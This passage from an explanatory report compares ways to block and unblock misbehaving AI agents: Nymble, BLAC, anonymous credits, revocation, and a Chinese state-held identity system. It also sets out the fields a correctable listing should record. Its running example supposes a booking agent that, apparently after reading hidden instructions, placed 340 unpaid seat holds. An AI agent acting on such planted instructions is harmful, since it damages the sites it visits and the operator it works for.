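Two academic schemes from 2007 handle unblocking better. Both were designed to let sites such as Wikipedia block individual vandals who used Tor, a network that hides people's IP addresses, without blocking everyone else on it.

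In Nymble, one server gives each user a pseudonym based on their network address. A second server sees only the pseudonym and turns it into short-lived tickets for a particular site. If the site complains about a ticket, the second server gives it a key that lets it recognise the same user's later tickets, but not their earlier ones. The block ends automatically after a fixed period, such as a day. The two servers could identify the user only by working together.

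BLAC, short for Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials, needs no such servers. Every visit leaves a coded ticket, and a site blocks someone by putting their ticket on its list. To get in, a user's software proves that none of the listed tickets belongs to the user, without revealing which tickets do. The software can also check the list for the user's own tickets, so a blocked user finds out about the block. If the site deletes the ticket, the user can return immediately, and nobody has to learn who it was. The proof takes longer with every ticket on the list. Both schemes also assume that users can't easily get a second address or credential.

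### China's state-held identities

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system that hides an agent's owner from websites but lets the state identify them. Two government bodies each hold half of the link between owner and agent. The Ministry of Public Security can identify only the owner, and the State Information Center, part of China's economic planning agency, can identify only the agent.

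1. The ministry verifies the person once, with a face check, and gives the State Information Center a reference number that stands for them.
2. The person registers each agent's public key with the State Information Center, which issues a credential saying that the agent belongs to a verified person.
3. When a site demands it, the agent produces a fresh proof from this credential. The site learns that a real person stands behind the agent, but not who, and keeps the proof as a record.
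4. To trace an agent, a legal authority orders the State Information Center to hand over the reference number, then orders the ministry to match it to a name.

Companies can register too, through a business registry instead of the ministry's identity check. Registration is voluntary, but it will become hard to avoid if many sites require it.

A site can refuse an agent, but it can't ban the unknown person behind it, who can register another. Only the state can ban that person. The system can cut off all of one person's agents without revealing the person's name, starting with the next request that a site checks. This has been called a "pseudonymous kill switch". Blocklisting someone requires a formal request from an authorised government agency. The State Information Center could technically do it without one, but its procedures forbid this.

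According to the paper, nobody has settled which agencies may request a blocklisting, whether a blocklisting cancels existing credentials or only prevents new ones, what appeal the person has, or whether anyone will publish statistics. Officials don't notify the people they trace. Each body may log its half of a trace, but no overseer can currently combine the two logs to check the whole trace.

Splitting the link protects people from a data breach or a curious employee at either body, but not from the state, which can compel both. An offender can also pay or coerce someone else to pass the face check, and one successful check is enough to register any number of agents.

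The authors disclose that they are insiders. Yifan He founded and runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the system and owns part of the joint venture that operates it. The co-authors work for the State Information Center, the national business registry and CNNIC, the internet registry that issues the agents' addresses. Their admissions are somewhat credible because they go against the authors' interests, but outsiders can't inspect the system to check the other claims.

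He and colleagues wrote before the public launch, which they expected between July and September 2026, and reported no data from real use. The launch has not been confirmed. Several other agent-identity services appeared in China that autumn and could easily be mistaken for this system. Xinhua (2026) reports that a state research academy began a trial in Xiamen in September, after an earlier one in Beijing. In October, IT168 (2026) reported that CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud had launched a platform that issues "digital passports" to agents. China National Radio (2026) reports that another registration platform opened at a conference in Wuzhen in November, but doesn't name its operator. None of these reports mentions a link split between two agencies.

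### The booking agent under each design

Suppose 20 sites use each design in turn. The ticket site complains about the 340 seat holds, and the travel firm fixes its agent the next morning.

With a central bureau, all 20 sites may refuse the agent by the afternoon. The bureau can notify the firm, read its logs and change the entry, and the sites will admit the agent again at their next lookup. If the bureau is slow or stubborn, the firm can't book anywhere.

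If each site chooses which lists to follow, perhaps eight of the 20 follow the ticket site's. The firm loses those eight and keeps working with the other 12. When the ticket site withdraws its entry, six of the eight drop it automatically. The other two had typed it into their own lists, so the firm has to find them and ask them to remove it.

An issuer may be the best judge of what went wrong. If it also hosts the model, its logs may contain the hidden instructions that the agent read but the ticket site never saw. It could suspend the agent, confirm the new limit of four holds and lift the suspension the same day. During the suspension, every site that requires the credential would refuse the agent.

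Anonymous credits could have prevented most of the harm. Suppose the ticket site gives each newcomer ten credits, takes one for every hold and returns it when the customer pays. The agent would have run out after ten unpaid holds. Only the ticket site would then refuse it, and the firm would have to wait for a new credential there. Under the version that ends a credential everywhere, the firm would lose access to all 20 sites and have no listing to appeal.

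Under the Chinese system, the ticket site could refuse to serve the agent, but it would have to persuade a government agency to take any wider action. An agency probably wouldn't act over some seat holds, so the firm would keep access to the other 19 sites. If an agency did act, the firm could lose every agent it runs and would have no established way to appeal.

| Design | Who decides | Sites that one error can close | How a correction arrives | How an offender might return | What it reveals about users |
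|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bureau | The bureau | Every subscriber | At the next lookup | Under a new identity, unless the bureau checks operators | The bureau can see which agents visit which sites |
| Lists that sites choose | Each list's publisher | Its followers, and anyone who copied the entry | When followers reread the list; hand copies miss it | Under a new identity, or at sites that follow other lists | Anyone can read a public list |
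| Revocation | The issuer | Every site that requires the credential | At the next status check | Through another issuer | The issuer knows the operator, and perhaps where its agent goes |
| Anonymous credentials (ARC with each site's own ACT credits) | Each site | One | With a new credential | Through another account on the platform | Very little |
| State-held identity | Authorised agencies | Every site that requires registration | At the next checked request, if officials order it | Through a stand-in who passes the face check | Sites see the agent but no name; the state can find the name |

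Sites can use more than one design. Anonymous credits suit routine limits on individual users, where a mistake should stay on one site. For serious misconduct by an operator, errors have the best chance of being corrected on a list that sites choose to follow and check live. No single body can then shut the operator out everywhere, and no subscriber needs to keep a copy. Correction still depends on what each entry contains.

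### What each listing should record

The table shows a record for the booking agent with enough detail to be corrected. The 30-day expiry and the listing number are invented.

| Field | Entry for the booking agent | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Listing number | 4071 | Lets later records refer to this one |
| Party | The travel firm's booking agent, with its key | Keeps the block off the firm's other services |
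| Conduct | 340 unpaid seat holds in 20 minutes | Gives the firm something specific to answer |
| Date | The day of the holds | Shows whether the agent has changed since |
| Original reporter | The ticket site | Shows who can confirm or withdraw the claim |
| Evidence | A fingerprint of the site's logs | Lets a reviewer check that nobody has altered them |
| Response and expiry | Four holds at a time, for 30 days | Ends the restriction if everyone forgets about it |
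| Status | Active, disputed or withdrawn | Warns subscribers about an open appeal |
| Copied from | Blank | In a copy, gives the original's number |
| Signature | The ticket site's and the list keeper's | Proves who made the entry and that nobody has changed it |

The evidence field only has to contain a fingerprint, a short code computed from the logs that changes if anyone edits them. The ticket site can keep the logs private and show them only to the firm and a reviewer.

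The list keeper withdraws the listing by publishing a signed record with the same number and a later date. Subscribers' software uses the latest record, so nobody can restore the listing by sending out the old version. The withdrawal should stay available at least until the original would have expired, because old copies may still be circulating. A site that never checks for updates will still drop the entry after 30 days, provided its software enforces the expiry date.

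The "copied from" field lets software avoid counting copies of an entry as independent evidence. If a hotel site finds the booking agent on three lists and all three entries carry the number 4071, its software can count them once.

A careless or dishonest site might leave that field blank and present a copied accusation as its own. Web Bot Auth offers a partial check, because an agent's signature covers the domain it is visiting. A hotel site that never dealt with the booking agent has no requests signed for its domain, so it can't back up its claim. But the signature needn't cover what the agent asked for, so a signed request can prove that the agent visited without proving that it held any seats.

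Reporters should also name their detection software, so that subscribers don't treat two reports from the same product as independent.

### What remains untested

No one has published a test of any of the five designs on a shared blocklist of AI agents that includes wrong entries. Cloudflare measured how much computing time ARC and ACT need and built a demonstration in which an agent gets three credits and spends one each time it fetches a pizza menu. This work shows that the cryptography can run, but not what happens to a customer when a site wrongly ends their credential. He and colleagues promise to report how often officials trace agents once the system is in use, though some of the figures may be government secrets. Their list of questions for that report doesn't include how many blocklistings were mistaken.

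The most useful missing figure is how long sites keep refusing an agent after its listing is withdrawn. A list keeper could measure this much as Kaspersky measured the spread of false malware labels. With subscribers' consent, it could list a few harmless test agents, withdraw the listings after a day and keep sending the agents to every site until all the sites let them in.
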